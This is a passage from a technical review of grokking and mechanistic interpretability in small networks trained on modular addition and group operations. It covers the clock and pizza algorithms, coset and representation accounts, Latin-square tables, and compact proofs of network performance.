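s(x) = 1 / (1 − x)   if x < 0
```

StableMax turns a logit of 25 for the right answer and 0 for the others into 26 and 1, which a computer can add without rounding error. Without StableMax, a network with two hidden layers, trained on 40% of the sums modulo 113 without weight decay, never did better than chance on new sums. With StableMax it grokked, while its weight norm rose substantially.

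To prevent naïve loss minimisation, they removed the part of each gradient that points along the current weights θ:

```
g_new = g − (θ·g / θ·θ) θ
```

With this change, networks generalised without first overfitting, in one case within 400 steps. Weight decay has a similar but slower effect. It pulls the weights back along the same direction, but they still grow until scaling them further would increase the weight penalty more than it reduces the training loss. The other parts of the gradient determine how the weights change only after that point.

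Besides being more precise than the softmax, StableMax keeps gradients larger when the logits are large, which could speed up late learning even on a computer that never rounded. Comparing number formats isolates the effect of rounding better because it leaves the loss function unchanged. Networks with float64 in the softmax collapsed later than those with float32 and generalised further, so rounding does stop some networks partway. But when networks were trained on 40% of the table, float64 was not enough for full generalisation. Lyu and colleagues saw extremely slow progress without weight decay, which suggests that ordinary cross-entropy may take impractically long to reach full generalisation even when the gradients do not round to zero.

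This account fits most of the table. Squared error penalises logits that overshoot their target, so scaling them up indefinitely does not reduce the loss, and shallow networks can grok without weight decay. However, Prieto and colleagues found that networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalise under the same conditions, which this account does not explain. With cross-entropy, more data makes memorising harder and postpones collapse. Power and colleagues used half the division table in their run, while Nanda and colleagues' standard set-up used 30% of its table. Prieto and colleagues also suggest that slingshots may prevent complete collapse. Either difference could explain why one transformer grokked and the other did not, but nobody in these studies varied them one at a time between the two set-ups.

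The encoding of the input numbers also affects the delay. When Prieto and colleagues gave each number a random 14-digit binary code instead of a one-hot vector with 113 entries, training and test accuracy rose together without weight decay. The delay therefore depends on how easily the network can memorise its examples and is not inherent to modular addition.

### Conflicts and common ground

Circuit efficiency and the theorem of Lyu and colleagues largely describe the same preference. A solution with a large margin produces a large lead for the right answer with weights of a given size, which is close to what Varma and colleagues mean by efficiency. This is also consistent with ungrokking, because the margin depends only on the training examples, and removing enough of them can leave a memorising solution with the largest margin.

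The lazy-to-rich account describes the stage before this preference takes over. Kumar and colleagues propose that what others call memorising is lazy training, and Lyu and colleagues reach a similar picture mathematically. Prieto and colleagues accept that lazy training explains much of the delay, and add a reason why a network trained with cross-entropy often cannot leave this stage without regularisation. Each of these accounts is compatible with most of the others.

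Studies conflict over the role of the weight norm. If generalisation requires the norm to fall into a particular zone, networks should not grok while it rises, but networks trained by Kumar and colleagues and by Prieto and colleagues did. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still calls the norm's causal role unclear. The evidence seems good enough to conclude that a falling norm is one common route to generalisation but not a requirement.

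The accounts also differ on why generalisation is slow. Varma and colleagues treat slowness as a property of the circuits that compute the answer. But networks learned the same kind of task quickly when Kumar and colleagues reduced the output scale, when Prieto and colleagues removed part of the gradient, and when Hampton and colleagues fixed the length of the internal vectors. The slowness more likely comes from the usual training set-up.

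The suddenness of the change is harder to explain. Lyu and colleagues derive a sudden change for large initial weights, but the transformers of Nanda and colleagues grokked from initial weights of ordinary size. Prieto and colleagues leave the question to future work. Part of the explanation may be unrelated to memorisation, since networks also improve abruptly on some tasks when every training example is new.

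### Why the general solution uses waves

None of this explains why the network adds with sines and cosines instead of some other general method. Gromov showed that they are at least a natural choice by writing down weights that solve modular addition exactly in the limit of a very wide network. This network has one hidden layer, and each neuron squares its input instead of applying a ReLU. Each neuron has a frequency w = 2πk/P and two random shifts, φ and ψ. Its input weights are cos(wa + φ) for the number a and cos(wb + ψ) for b, and its output weight for the answer c is cos(wc + φ + ψ).

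Squaring the sum of the first two produces the product that the angle-addition identities need:

```
2 cos(wa + φ) cos(wb + ψ) = cos(w(a+b) + φ + ψ) + cos(w(a−b) + φ − ψ)
```

Multiplying this by the neuron's weight to c gives ½ cos(w(a+b−c)), plus terms that still contain φ or ψ. *To grok or not to grok* (2023) explains that, because these shifts are random, the terms containing them cancel when summed over many neurons, leaving only the useful cosine term. Summed over all frequencies, that term peaks at the right answer. Gromov found that several optimisers arrive at approximately these weights, with and without regularisation. Doshi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Modular Polynomials*, found similar periodic weights in networks trained to add four numbers modulo 11.

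An explicit solution shows that a network can do the addition with waves, but not that training should favour them. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason it should, which is that this kind of network needs waves to reach the largest possible margin. The theorem, as *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates it, applies to networks with squaring neurons and a width of at least 4(P − 1), which is 448 for P = 113. If such a network has the largest possible margin on the whole addition table, each neuron uses a single frequency and has cosine weights whose shifts match as in Gromov's solution, and the network as a whole uses every frequency from 1 to (P − 1)/2.

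Using all the frequencies helps because the margin depends on the closest wrong answer, and weighting them equally puts every wrong answer equally far behind the correct one. Spreading a total weight of 5 evenly over all 56 frequencies would give a margin of 5.04, compared with 2.41 for the five key frequencies of Nanda and colleagues' network.

Together with the result of Lyu and colleagues, this nearly explains the whole process, because late training increases the margin and a large margin requires waves. But the two theorems do not fully connect. The theorem of Lyu and colleagues guarantees only that training approaches a solution meeting the basic conditions for a maximum, which may not be the true maximum, and the other theorem assumes that the network was trained on the whole table. The transformer also used only five frequencies, although its 512 neurons would satisfy the width condition.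 One possible reason is that weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights. Doubling all the weights of a squaring neuron multiplies its effect on the logits by eight but this sum by only four, so a few strong neurons can match the effect of many weak ones with a smaller penalty. The theorems do not cover whether something similar limits the number of frequencies in a transformer, which has attention heads and ReLU neurons.

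## Whether different networks learn the same algorithm

Every network that Nanda and colleagues trained with weight decay and that generalised seemed to use some variation of the Fourier addition circuit. But their networks were similar, all being transformers with one or two layers and ordinary attention. The universality hypothesis, which Olah and colleagues proposed for image classifiers, is that networks trained on similar tasks develop similar features and circuits. If it's true, findings from one network carry over to others; otherwise, researchers may have to analyse each network separately.

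In a weak form of the hypothesis, networks trained on the same task use the same family of features, such as waves. In a strong form, they also combine those features by the same algorithm. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) defines the strong form more strictly, requiring every network to use exactly the same features. Modular addition doesn't meet that definition, because the key frequencies differ from seed to seed.

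### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention. In others, the researchers fixed the attention to weight every position equally, whatever the input. Both kinds learned to add perfectly and arranged the numbers on circles. But an attention head can multiply only if its weights depend on the input, so the networks with fixed attention could not use their heads to multiply waves.

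These networks used what Zhong and colleagues call the pizza algorithm. The Fourier addition circuit (the "clock") moves a point around the edge of a circle, whereas the pizza algorithm works inside it. It takes the midpoint between a's point and b's point, which has the coordinates

```
½ [cos(w_k a) + cos(w_k b)] = cos(w_k(a−b)/2) · cos(w_k(a+b)/2)
½ [sin(w_k a) + sin(w_k b)] = cos(w_k(a−b)/2) · sin(w_k(a+b)/2)
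```

All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2, and so does the midpoint of 12 and 4. The midpoint of 7 and 9 lies towards 8, on the opposite side of the same line. All three pairs add up to 4 o'clock. The lines for different sums cut the disc into slices, and the network has to find the right line while ignoring the side of the centre. It does this with absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily supply. The two algorithms produce these logits at each frequency:

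```
clock:  cos(w_k(a+b−c))
pizza:  |cos(w_k(a−b)/2)| · cos(w_k(a+b−c))
```

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. The right answer still scores highest, but its lead shrinks as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the pairs 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 all have the centre as their midpoint, although their sums differ. Because 59 is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the factor still falls as low as 0.027.

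Using several frequencies helps because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When the experimenters kept only one circle in a pizza network's embedding, it got 32.8% of the sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b. With three circles, it got 91.4% right, and a clock network got every sum right.

Two measures distinguish the pizza and clock algorithms. Gradient symmetricity is the cosine similarity between a logit's gradients with respect to the embeddings of a and b. It is close to 1 for a pizza network, which uses only the sum of the two embeddings, and lower for a clock network, where the effect of changing a's embedding depends on b. Distance irrelevance is the average standard deviation of the correct answer's logit among pairs with the same a − b, divided by its standard deviation over all pairs. It is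 near 0 if a − b largely determines the logit.

| | Fixed attention (pizza) | Ordinary attention (clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

With one circle kept, the pizza formula explained more than 99% of the variance in the pizza network's logits, and the clock formula still explained about 75%. The clock formula explained a similar share (71–74%) in Nanda and colleagues' dropout networks, so a fit of that size does not show which algorithm a network uses.

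Zhong and colleagues then varied the attention gradually by replacing each head's attention matrix M with αM + (1 − α)J, where J is a matrix of ones. Setting α = 0 gives fixed attention, and α = 1 gives ordinary attention. The networks used the pizza algorithm at low α and the clock algorithm at high α, with a fairly sharp transition between them. The transition came at a higher α in wider networks. The researchers attribute this to extra width making the linear layers more capable, while an attention weight remains a single number. Some networks near the transition may use the clock at some frequencies and the pizza at others.

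These results count against strong universality, because one training setting changed the algorithm while the task and the accuracy stayed the same. They also leave some doubt about the weak form, since the comparison covers only networks with clearly circular embeddings. These were 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6–12% of those with two to four layers. In the rest, the embeddings traced lines or more complicated curves. But the rest may well use waves too, because the test for circles requires each of the four strongest directions in the embedding to be almost a single wave, and a network that mixes two frequencies in one direction would fail it.

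Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that clock and pizza are two different algorithms. They downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, grouped the neurons by frequency, and examined the neurons' inputs for every pair of numbers a and b. In a true clock network, these inputs should form a circle, with one point for each sum. Both networks produced a filled disc, as the pizza algorithm does, and two directions explained more than 99% of the variance. The neurons in both networks also responded most strongly when a and b were close together.

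Nanda and colleagues' network partly fits this picture. Its heads supplied products at only two of the five key frequencies, but at all five they passed on a plain sum of the embeddings, which is the starting point of the pizza algorithm. However, despite the shared disc, a − b influenced one network's logits much more than the other's. Plausibly, both kinds of network begin by adding embeddings, and those with ordinary attention compensate better for the distance between a and b.

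### Representations and cosets

Modular addition is one example of a group. A group is a set with an associative rule for combining two elements, an identity element that changes nothing, and an inverse for every element. The smallest group in which the order of combination matters is S3, which consists of the six ways to rearrange the contents of three positions. Here ab means doing b first, then a.

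A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each element, so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix for their combination. For S3, the three positions can be placed at the corners of an equilateral triangle centred on the origin. Each of the six rearrangements then rotates or reflects the triangle, and can be described by a 2 × 2 matrix. This representation is irreducible, meaning that it does not split into smaller ones. Another representation, the sign, assigns 1 to rearrangements made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the others. For addition modulo P, each frequency k gives a representation that assigns to n the rotation by w_k n.

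A subgroup is a smaller group inside a larger one, and its cosets divide the larger group into equal parts. Two of the six rearrangements in S3 leave the contents of position 3 in place, and these two form a subgroup. Its cosets sort the six rearrangements into three pairs, according to where each sends the contents of position 3. Sorting them by which position's contents end up in position 3 gives the other kind of coset. The two kinds are called left and right cosets.

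Chughtai and colleagues claimed that networks compose group elements by multiplying representation matrices. In their account, the embedding stores the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), and the MLP multiplies them to get ρ(ab). The network then scores each answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c)⁻¹. The trace is highest when this product is the identity matrix, as it is when c = ab, so the correct answer gets the highest score. For modular addition the trace is 2 cos(w_k(a+b−c)), which makes the clock algorithm a special case.

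Chughtai and colleagues' main evidence came from an MLP with one hidden layer, trained on the group S5. Its embeddings used only 17 of a possible 120 independent directions, 16 for the entries of the 4 × 4 standard representation and one for the sign representation. Traces from these two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Deleting the part of the neurons' output that matched ρ(ab), the standard representation's matrix for the product ab, raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55. They found similar patterns in MLPs and transformers trained on seven groups, but the choice and number of representations varied with the random seed.

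Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the set-up for S5 and S6 and reached a different conclusion. Their account is easiest to follow in S3. Suppose a neuron helps determine whether ab sends the contents of position 1 to position 3. It takes a value that depends on which position's contents a sends to position 3, and subtracts a value that depends on where b sends the contents of position 1. If the values for the three positions are 1, 0 and −1, the difference is zero exactly when the positions match, which is when ab sends 1 to 3. Two ReLU neurons with opposite signs together give the absolute value of the difference, so if either is active, ab does not send 1 to 3. Enough such tests rule out every answer but the correct one.

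In 128 networks trained on S5 and 100 trained on S6, Stander and colleagues found that the vast majority of neurons had almost constant inputs on each coset of some subgroup. Removing the neurons without this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication, apart from multiplying the signs of permutations. Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value in the trained networks lowered the loss. Their account explains the drop, because one neuron could then do a coset test that normally takes two.

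The logits cannot settle the dispute. A network that worked by cosets could score an answer c by counting the positions whose contents c and ab send to the same place. In S3, this count is always one more than the trace:

| Answer c | Trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c)⁻¹ | Positions on which c and ab agree |
|---|---|---|
| the right answer, ab | 2 | 3 |
| the three answers one swap away | 0 | 1 |
| the two answers that differ in every position | −1 | 0 |

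Adding 1 to every logit does not change the predictions or the loss, so the two algorithms cannot be told apart by either measure. The same is true for the standard representation of S5, which Chughtai and colleagues' network mainly used.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) explains why both teams also found support in the weights. In S3, let v₁, v₂ and v₃ be the corners of the triangle. If a sends position 3 to position 1, its matrix ρ(a) turns v₃ into v₁. Suppose a neuron's weight for a is u · ρ(a)v₃, where u is any fixed direction. This weight is a weighted sum of the matrix's entries, as Chughtai and colleagues' account requires. It also takes only three values, one for each coset, as Stander and colleagues' account requires.

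Wu and colleagues use the term ρ-set for a set of vectors that a representation only shuffles, like these corners. In their account, the network needs a neuron for every pair of vectors in a ρ-set. This also explains why networks trained on S5 learn the standard representation more often than another one with matrices of the same size. The smallest ρ-set has five vectors for the standard representation and ten for the other, so they need 25 and 100 neurons respectively.

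Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by using each one to prove a minimum accuracy for 100 networks trained on S5, without running every input. Using the coset explanation, they could prove only a bound of 0% for every network. Their own explanation gave a bound of nearly 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the others, many of which turned out not to follow the ρ-set pattern. They therefore claim to understand only about half of the networks. They also caution that a 0% bound is weak evidence against an explanation, because the proof may make needlessly pessimistic assumptions.

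Both earlier teams had described individual neurons correctly and backed their accounts with interventions, but they left unclear how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues did not show how ReLUs multiply the matrices, and Stander and colleagues did not specify which values the cosets must have. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not be using the coset algorithm as described, and the results still appeared to support that algorithm. Deleting important neurons hurts performance under either account, so a successful ablation supports a particular explanation only if rival explanations predict a different result.

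The weak form of universality remains fairly well supported after this dispute, since both properties appeared in all the networks that Wu and colleagues examined. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) add theoretical support in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*. They proved that in an idealised network with squaring neurons, trained on a group's whole table, each neuron almost surely settles on a single irreducible representation (together with its complex conjugate). If the order of combination does not matter, each neuron settles on whichever representation is dominant at the start, and is equally likely to end up with any except the trivial one. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists the question of which representations training selects for groups in general as an open problem.

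### One abstract algorithm

McCracken and colleagues argue that the clock, pizza and coset circuits are all versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets one find a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The numbers that leave a given remainder form a coset, and the answer is the number that belongs to both cosets.

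A wave can pick out a coset too. For addition modulo 66, a wave with frequency 11 depends only on the remainder after division by 6, so a neuron that follows it responds identically to 0, 6, 12 and so on. With modulus 67, the same frequency puts these numbers close together on the circle but not at the same point, so the neuron's response changes gradually from one to the next. McCracken and colleagues call such a set of neighbours on the circle an approximate coset. Their abstract algorithm uses a few random frequencies, whose number grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the modulus. At each frequency, it has neurons that respond to approximate cosets containing the answer. Adding up the neurons' outputs gives the correct answer a clearly higher score than any other.

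They tested this on MLPs and transformers with one to four layers. The sum of a wave in a and a wave in b at the same frequency described nearly every first-layer neuron well, and replacing the neurons with these formulas usually kept the accuracy at 100%. Networks trained on addition modulo 66 also favoured frequencies that give exact cosets, as expected if they were approximating the theorem.

Strong universality looks much more plausible at this level of description, but that is because the description leaves out details that can matter. For instance, it does not determine whether a network will perform poorly when a and b are on opposite sides of a circle, which distinguishes the pizza from the clock. Whether two networks use "the same algorithm" therefore depends partly on what one wants to predict about them.

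The number of frequencies a network uses also varies. MLPs with one hidden layer and no learned embedding use all the available frequencies, as the maximum-margin theorem requires. Adding an embedding or another layer cuts the number to a handful, which may be why Nanda and colleagues' transformer used only five. McCracken and colleagues do not know why the number drops. They also leave open whether approximate cosets describe networks trained on groups other than the cyclic and permutation groups.

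### Multiplication and the choice of basis

Multiplication seemed to be a clearer exception until *The Discrete-Log Clock* analysed it with the numbers ordered by their discrete logarithms. The same trained network looks completely different in the two orders:

| | Numbers in the usual order | Numbers ordered by discrete logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the embedding | 0.07 | 0.58 |
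| Key frequencies | none | 2, 8, 47 and 56 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their strength at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

In hindsight, this was to be expected, because multiplying non-zero numbers modulo 113 and adding numbers modulo 112 are the same task for a network that receives its numbers as arbitrary symbols.

The study also found only four to seven key frequencies for each of ten primes between 59 and 113. With the prime 113, about 80% of seeds showed the pattern, and the rest are unexplained. The evidence consists of patterns in the weights and in the neurons' outputs. The study did not use ablations, as Nanda and colleagues did, so its evidence for how the network stores numbers is stronger than its evidence for how the network multiplies them.

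Whether a network is legible thus depends on the basis used to describe its weights, and failing to find structure is weak evidence that there is none. In this case, mathematicians already knew how to turn multiplication into addition, so the alternative to try was obvious. Stander and colleagues had a similar advantage because they could check each neuron against all 156 subgroups of S5, but most tasks have no comparable list of candidates.

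### Tables that need not come from a group

In *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked which tables a network can complete. A Latin square is a table in which every symbol appears exactly once in each row and column. Latin squares include all group tables, as well as tables that don't come from any group.

The experimenters first disguised addition modulo 97 by shuffling the rows, the columns and the names of the answers separately. As a polynomial, x + y has two terms, while a shuffled version has 9,118 of a possible 9,409. The networks still grokked the shuffled tables in all 30 runs, which covered ten tables, with a median final accuracy of 100%. In another 24 runs, the networks trained on randomly assembled Latin squares, whose polynomials were just as complicated. These networks fitted their training data but got less than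 0.14% of the other entries right, compared with about 1% for guessing. They could do worse than chance because any symbol already seen in the same row or column is certain to be wrong.

Gu and colleagues also proved two results about large tables when a fixed share of the entries is available for training. One applies to commutative groups, where the order of the inputs does not matter. With high probability, every solution that fits the training entries by a set margin with the smallest possible weights also gets almost all the remaining entries right. The proof relies on the fact that a Fourier addition circuit with few frequencies can compute the whole table with small weights. The smallest solutions must therefore have small weights too, and there are too few small-weight solutions with many errors for any of them to be likely to fit a random training set. The result does not guarantee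 that training reaches one of the smallest solutions.

The other result is that no method, neural network or not, can reliably complete a random Latin square from a fixed share of its entries. There are at least (q/e²)^(q²) Latin squares of size q × q, so many that the training entries leave most of the table undetermined.

Between these extremes are tables that are only partly regular. Gu and colleagues trained networks on 30% of various tables with 64 symbols, with six runs for each:

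| Table | Median accuracy on the rest | Runs above 99% |
|---|---|---|
| six separate additions modulo 2 | 100% | 6 |
| addition modulo 64 | 94.9% | 3 |
| two separate additions modulo 8 | 94.1% | 2 |
| symmetries of a regular 32-sided polygon | 87.0% | 1 |
| addition modulo 8, combined with a random 8 × 8 Latin square | 23.1% | 1 |

The last table is not built from a group alone, yet one network learned it almost perfectly. On a similar table, which combined three additions modulo 2 with a random 8 × 8 square, median accuracy rose from 1.7% to 98.5% as the training share went from 20% to 40%. When the random part was a 32 × 32 square combined with a single addition modulo 2, networks got the addition right more than 98% of the time, but their complete answers were no better than guesses. An 8 × 8 square has only 64 entries, and each one affects 64 entries of the full table, so a network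 could conceivably store the small square and compute the rest. Gu and colleagues did not reverse-engineer these networks, so it is not known whether any of them works that way.

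## What complete understanding of a network would mean

Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had fully reverse-engineered the algorithm their networks learned. That leaves open how much of the network's behaviour the algorithm accounts for. Someone who claims to understand a network completely could mean at least five things, listed here from the least demanding to the most:

| Standard | What the explanation must do | Nanda and colleagues' main network |
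|---|---|---|
| Predicting outputs | reproduce the network's answers, and ideally its logits | yes for the answers, 95% of the variance for the logits |
| Naming the internal features | describe what the embedding, heads and neurons represent | mostly, with formulas for 433 of 512 neurons |
| Surviving ablation | identify parts the answers need and parts they don't | yes |
| Explaining every nonlinear step | derive each nonlinear output from the weights | yes for the attention heads, no for the ReLU |
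| Supporting a cheap guarantee | prove a minimum performance with less work than running every input | no |

Predicting a network's outputs is a weak test of understanding by itself, because "it adds modulo 113" predicts every answer equally well whether the network computes the sums or has memorized the whole table. Naming features and ablating them gives evidence about the network's internals, but ablation can still support a wrong account of how the features combine, as it did for networks trained on the permutation group S5.

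The main gap in Nanda and colleagues' account is that it does not explain how the ReLU produces products of waves. They also ran the network on all 12,769 input pairs, so their explanation did not reduce the amount of checking.

### An algorithm that does better than the network

Replacing the network's logits with the five-wave formula lowered the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Like the other ablations, this suggests that the network does not rely on a second method.

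But a complete account of the network would also reproduce its imperfections, and the formula omits whatever makes the real loss five times as high. The omission is small when measured in logits. Suppose one wrong answer received all the remaining probability. Its logit would be about 15.2 below the right answer's at the network's loss and 16.9 below at the formula's loss, a gap roughly a tenth larger.

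The formula's logits depend only on a + b − c, so if the formula described the network completely, the network would give the correct answer the same probability for all 12,769 sums. Any differences in that probability must come from the part of the network's behavior that the formula leaves out. That part is mostly noise when explaining how the network adds, but it is needed to predict where the network is most likely to fail.

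### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) write in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* that the MLP had remained a black box even in this much-studied case. Earlier researchers had described the waves that enter and leave the MLP, but they connected the two by running every input, and a list of what the MLP does for each input is no simpler than the MLP itself.

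Yip and colleagues studied one-layer transformers that use the pizza algorithm. They fixed the attention at ½ for each number and trained the networks on 80% of the sums modulo 59 until they got all 3,481 right. With the attention fixed, the ReLU in the MLP's 512 neurons is the only nonlinear step left to explain.

The MLP receives the midpoint between a's point and b's point on each circle. A neuron with frequency k takes a weighted sum of the midpoint's two coordinates, which gives, up to a constant,

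```
cos(w_k(a−b)/2) · cos(w_k(a+b)/2 + φ)
```

where the shift φ differs from neuron to neuron. The angle w_k(a+b)/2 is only half of the angle that identifies the answer, so the MLP has to double it.

Yip and colleagues found the key in the shifts. A neuron's weights to the possible answers c also form a wave, cos(w_k c + ψ), and ψ is almost exactly 2φ. The shifts φ are spread fairly evenly around the circle. With infinitely many neurons, one for every shift, the sum over neurons would become an integral with a simple value:

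```
∫ ReLU[cos(w_k(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(w_k c + 2φ) dφ  =  (2/3) cos(w_k(a+b−c))
(for φ from −π to π)
```

The right-hand side is the score that the network needs. With θ = w_k(a+b)/2 + φ, the second factor becomes cos(2θ − w_k(a+b−c)), a wave with two crests per turn. Without the ReLU, the first factor would be a wave with one crest per turn, and the product of the two would average to zero over a full turn. The ReLU cuts off the negative half of the one-crest wave. The remaining wave has a two-crest component, and the average of that component times the second factor gives the score.

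The factor cos(w_k(a−b)/2) only scales the result, and does so by its absolute value, as in the pizza formula. A negative factor flips the one-crest wave, but this is the same as moving θ by half a turn, which leaves a two-crest wave unchanged.

A real network has a limited number of neurons, a little over a hundred for k = 12 in the main example. Each neuron contributes a rectangle whose height is the value of the function inside the integral at that neuron's shift, and whose width is the neuron's overall strength. Together the rectangles approximate the area under the curve, as in introductory calculus.

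This description also leads to a guaranteed limit on the error for every input. Yip and colleagues split ReLU(x) into x/2 and |x|/2 and handled the linear half separately. For the other half, the curve is never steeper than 2, whatever a, b and c are, so at any point in a rectangle it differs from the rectangle's height by at most twice the distance to the neuron's shift. They added up these errors, with an allowance for the difference between ψ and 2φ, to get the limit. The calculation takes time proportional to the number of neurons plus 59, well within their target of time linear in the number of parameters. Running the MLP on every pair would instead take 3,481 passes through all its weights.

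| Key frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual error, from running every input | 5% | 3% | 5% | 3% |
| Proved limit on the error | 70% | 49% | 54% | 48% |

The percentages are relative to the average size of the integral, so any limit below 100% contains some information. The proved limits are still 10 to 16 times the actual errors. Yip and colleagues attribute this gap to not fully understanding how the errors of neighbouring rectangles cancel. The limits apply to the MLP's output at each frequency, not to the network's accuracy. An error half the size of the signal could change an answer, so the proof does not show that the network adds correctly.

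Opening up the MLP did turn up something that the earlier descriptions had missed. The clock formula explained 98% of the variance in this network's logits, and the pizza formula only 86%, although the network was supposed to use the pizza algorithm. When Yip and colleagues looked only at the contribution of |x|/2, the pizza formula explained 99% and the clock formula 85%. Most neurons also respond weakly to a second wave with twice their main frequency, and this adds a term to the logits proportional to

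```
−cos(w_k(a−b)) · cos(w_k(a+b−c))
```

When a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, the pizza formula's output is close to zero, but cos(w_k(a−b)) is close to −1, so the extra term favours the right answer and partly compensates for the pizza algorithm's weakness. Someone who looked only at the network's logits would have concluded that it used the clock algorithm.

Yip and colleagues trained another 150 networks with different seeds. In 100 of the 151, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights, and in another 27, fewer than ten neurons were exceptions. Of the 100, 78 had closely matching shifts at all key frequencies, but only 54 passed a test for evenly spread shifts. The integral was still accurate to within 10% for 295 of the 358 combinations of network and frequency in this group. The explanation therefore fits most of these networks but leaves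 a sizeable minority unexplained. It has not been shown to fit Nanda and colleagues' network, where the attention heads do part of the multiplication.

### Proofs shorter than a full check

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea, later used by Yip and colleagues, of measuring an explanation by the work it saves. Running a network on every possible input proves its accuracy without requiring any understanding of how it works. A much shorter proof has to use some fact about how the network works, so the proof's length indicates how much the prover understands. The accuracy bounds for the S5 networks in the previous section are proofs of this kind.

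Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92% over all 16.8 million possible sequences. Each network attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. If the sequence is 10, 12, 9 and 3, the 12 gets about 90% of the attention.

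Each proof has two parts: an argument that a certain calculation never overestimates the accuracy of a network of this design, and a record of carrying out the calculation. The record is by far the longer part, so Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by its number of arithmetic operations. They devised 102 strategies, including these:

| Strategy | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
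|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also assume the worst about numbers far below the largest | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of bounding sums | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second strategy works because attention produces a weighted average. If the network is right when each number in the sequence in turn fills all the remaining places, it is also right when those places hold a mixture of these numbers. Numbers well below the largest get little attention, so the third strategy can assume that the network copies them in the most harmful way possible without losing much.

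To measure understanding, Gross and colleagues counted how many numbers one would still need to describe the network's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about its structure were correct. The count was about a billion for running the network on every sequence, 16,000 for the second strategy, and 4,000 to 8,000 for the shortest proofs. By this measure, shorter proofs went with more understanding. This evidence is limited because 100 of the 102 strategies are variants of the same approach. The accuracy they could prove also depended on how well the explanation fitted the network, which adds some support. Several strategies treat the attention scores as a single pattern that rises with the size of the number, and these proved higher accuracy for networks whose scores came closer to that pattern.

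Gross and colleagues compare a proof to an ablation that replaces the unexplained parts of a network with the values that would do the most damage, instead of with zeros or averages. If the explanation is missing something, the accuracy that can be proved drops, whereas an ordinary ablation might show no effect.

The same caution causes the main difficulty. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, and each is close to a simple pattern with some small, apparently random deviations. In the real network these deviations mostly cancel. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and allowed for the worst combination of errors, their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof became worthless. (For comparison, 10,000 errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 100, but a proof that knows nothing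 about the signs has to allow for 10,000.)

Gross and colleagues call this structureless noise, and suspect there is often no short explanation for why it does not build up from layer to layer. That would be a serious obstacle in deep networks. They avoided the problem here by multiplying out some of the matrices, which made the proofs longer. They also acknowledge that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights about the networks.

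### Estimates instead of proofs

One way around the noise is to estimate how errors typically combine instead of proving a limit. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that helped fund the work of Gross and colleagues, has taken this approach. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) describes ARC's research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification, using mathematical explanations instead of natural-language ones.

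The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) defines an explanation of a network as a mechanistic estimate of the loss it was trained to minimise. A mechanistic estimate is deduced from the network's structure rather than generalised from a sample of its behaviour. Such an estimate can be poor. For example, if a network chooses between ten options, someone who has not looked at its weights can still give a mechanistic estimate of 10% accuracy.

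Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) concedes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that "mechanistic" has no clear definition. The working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. Winer illustrates this with the numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If 1,000 sampled numbers have a total score of 40, a sampling estimate would be 40/1,000. A mechanistic estimator might start by assuming that the scores are unrelated and equally often +1 and −1. After seeing the same sample, it would still expect the remaining scores to total zero, so it would estimate 40/2³⁰. If the assumption is wrong, the estimate may be bad, and improving it requires a better argument about prime factors.

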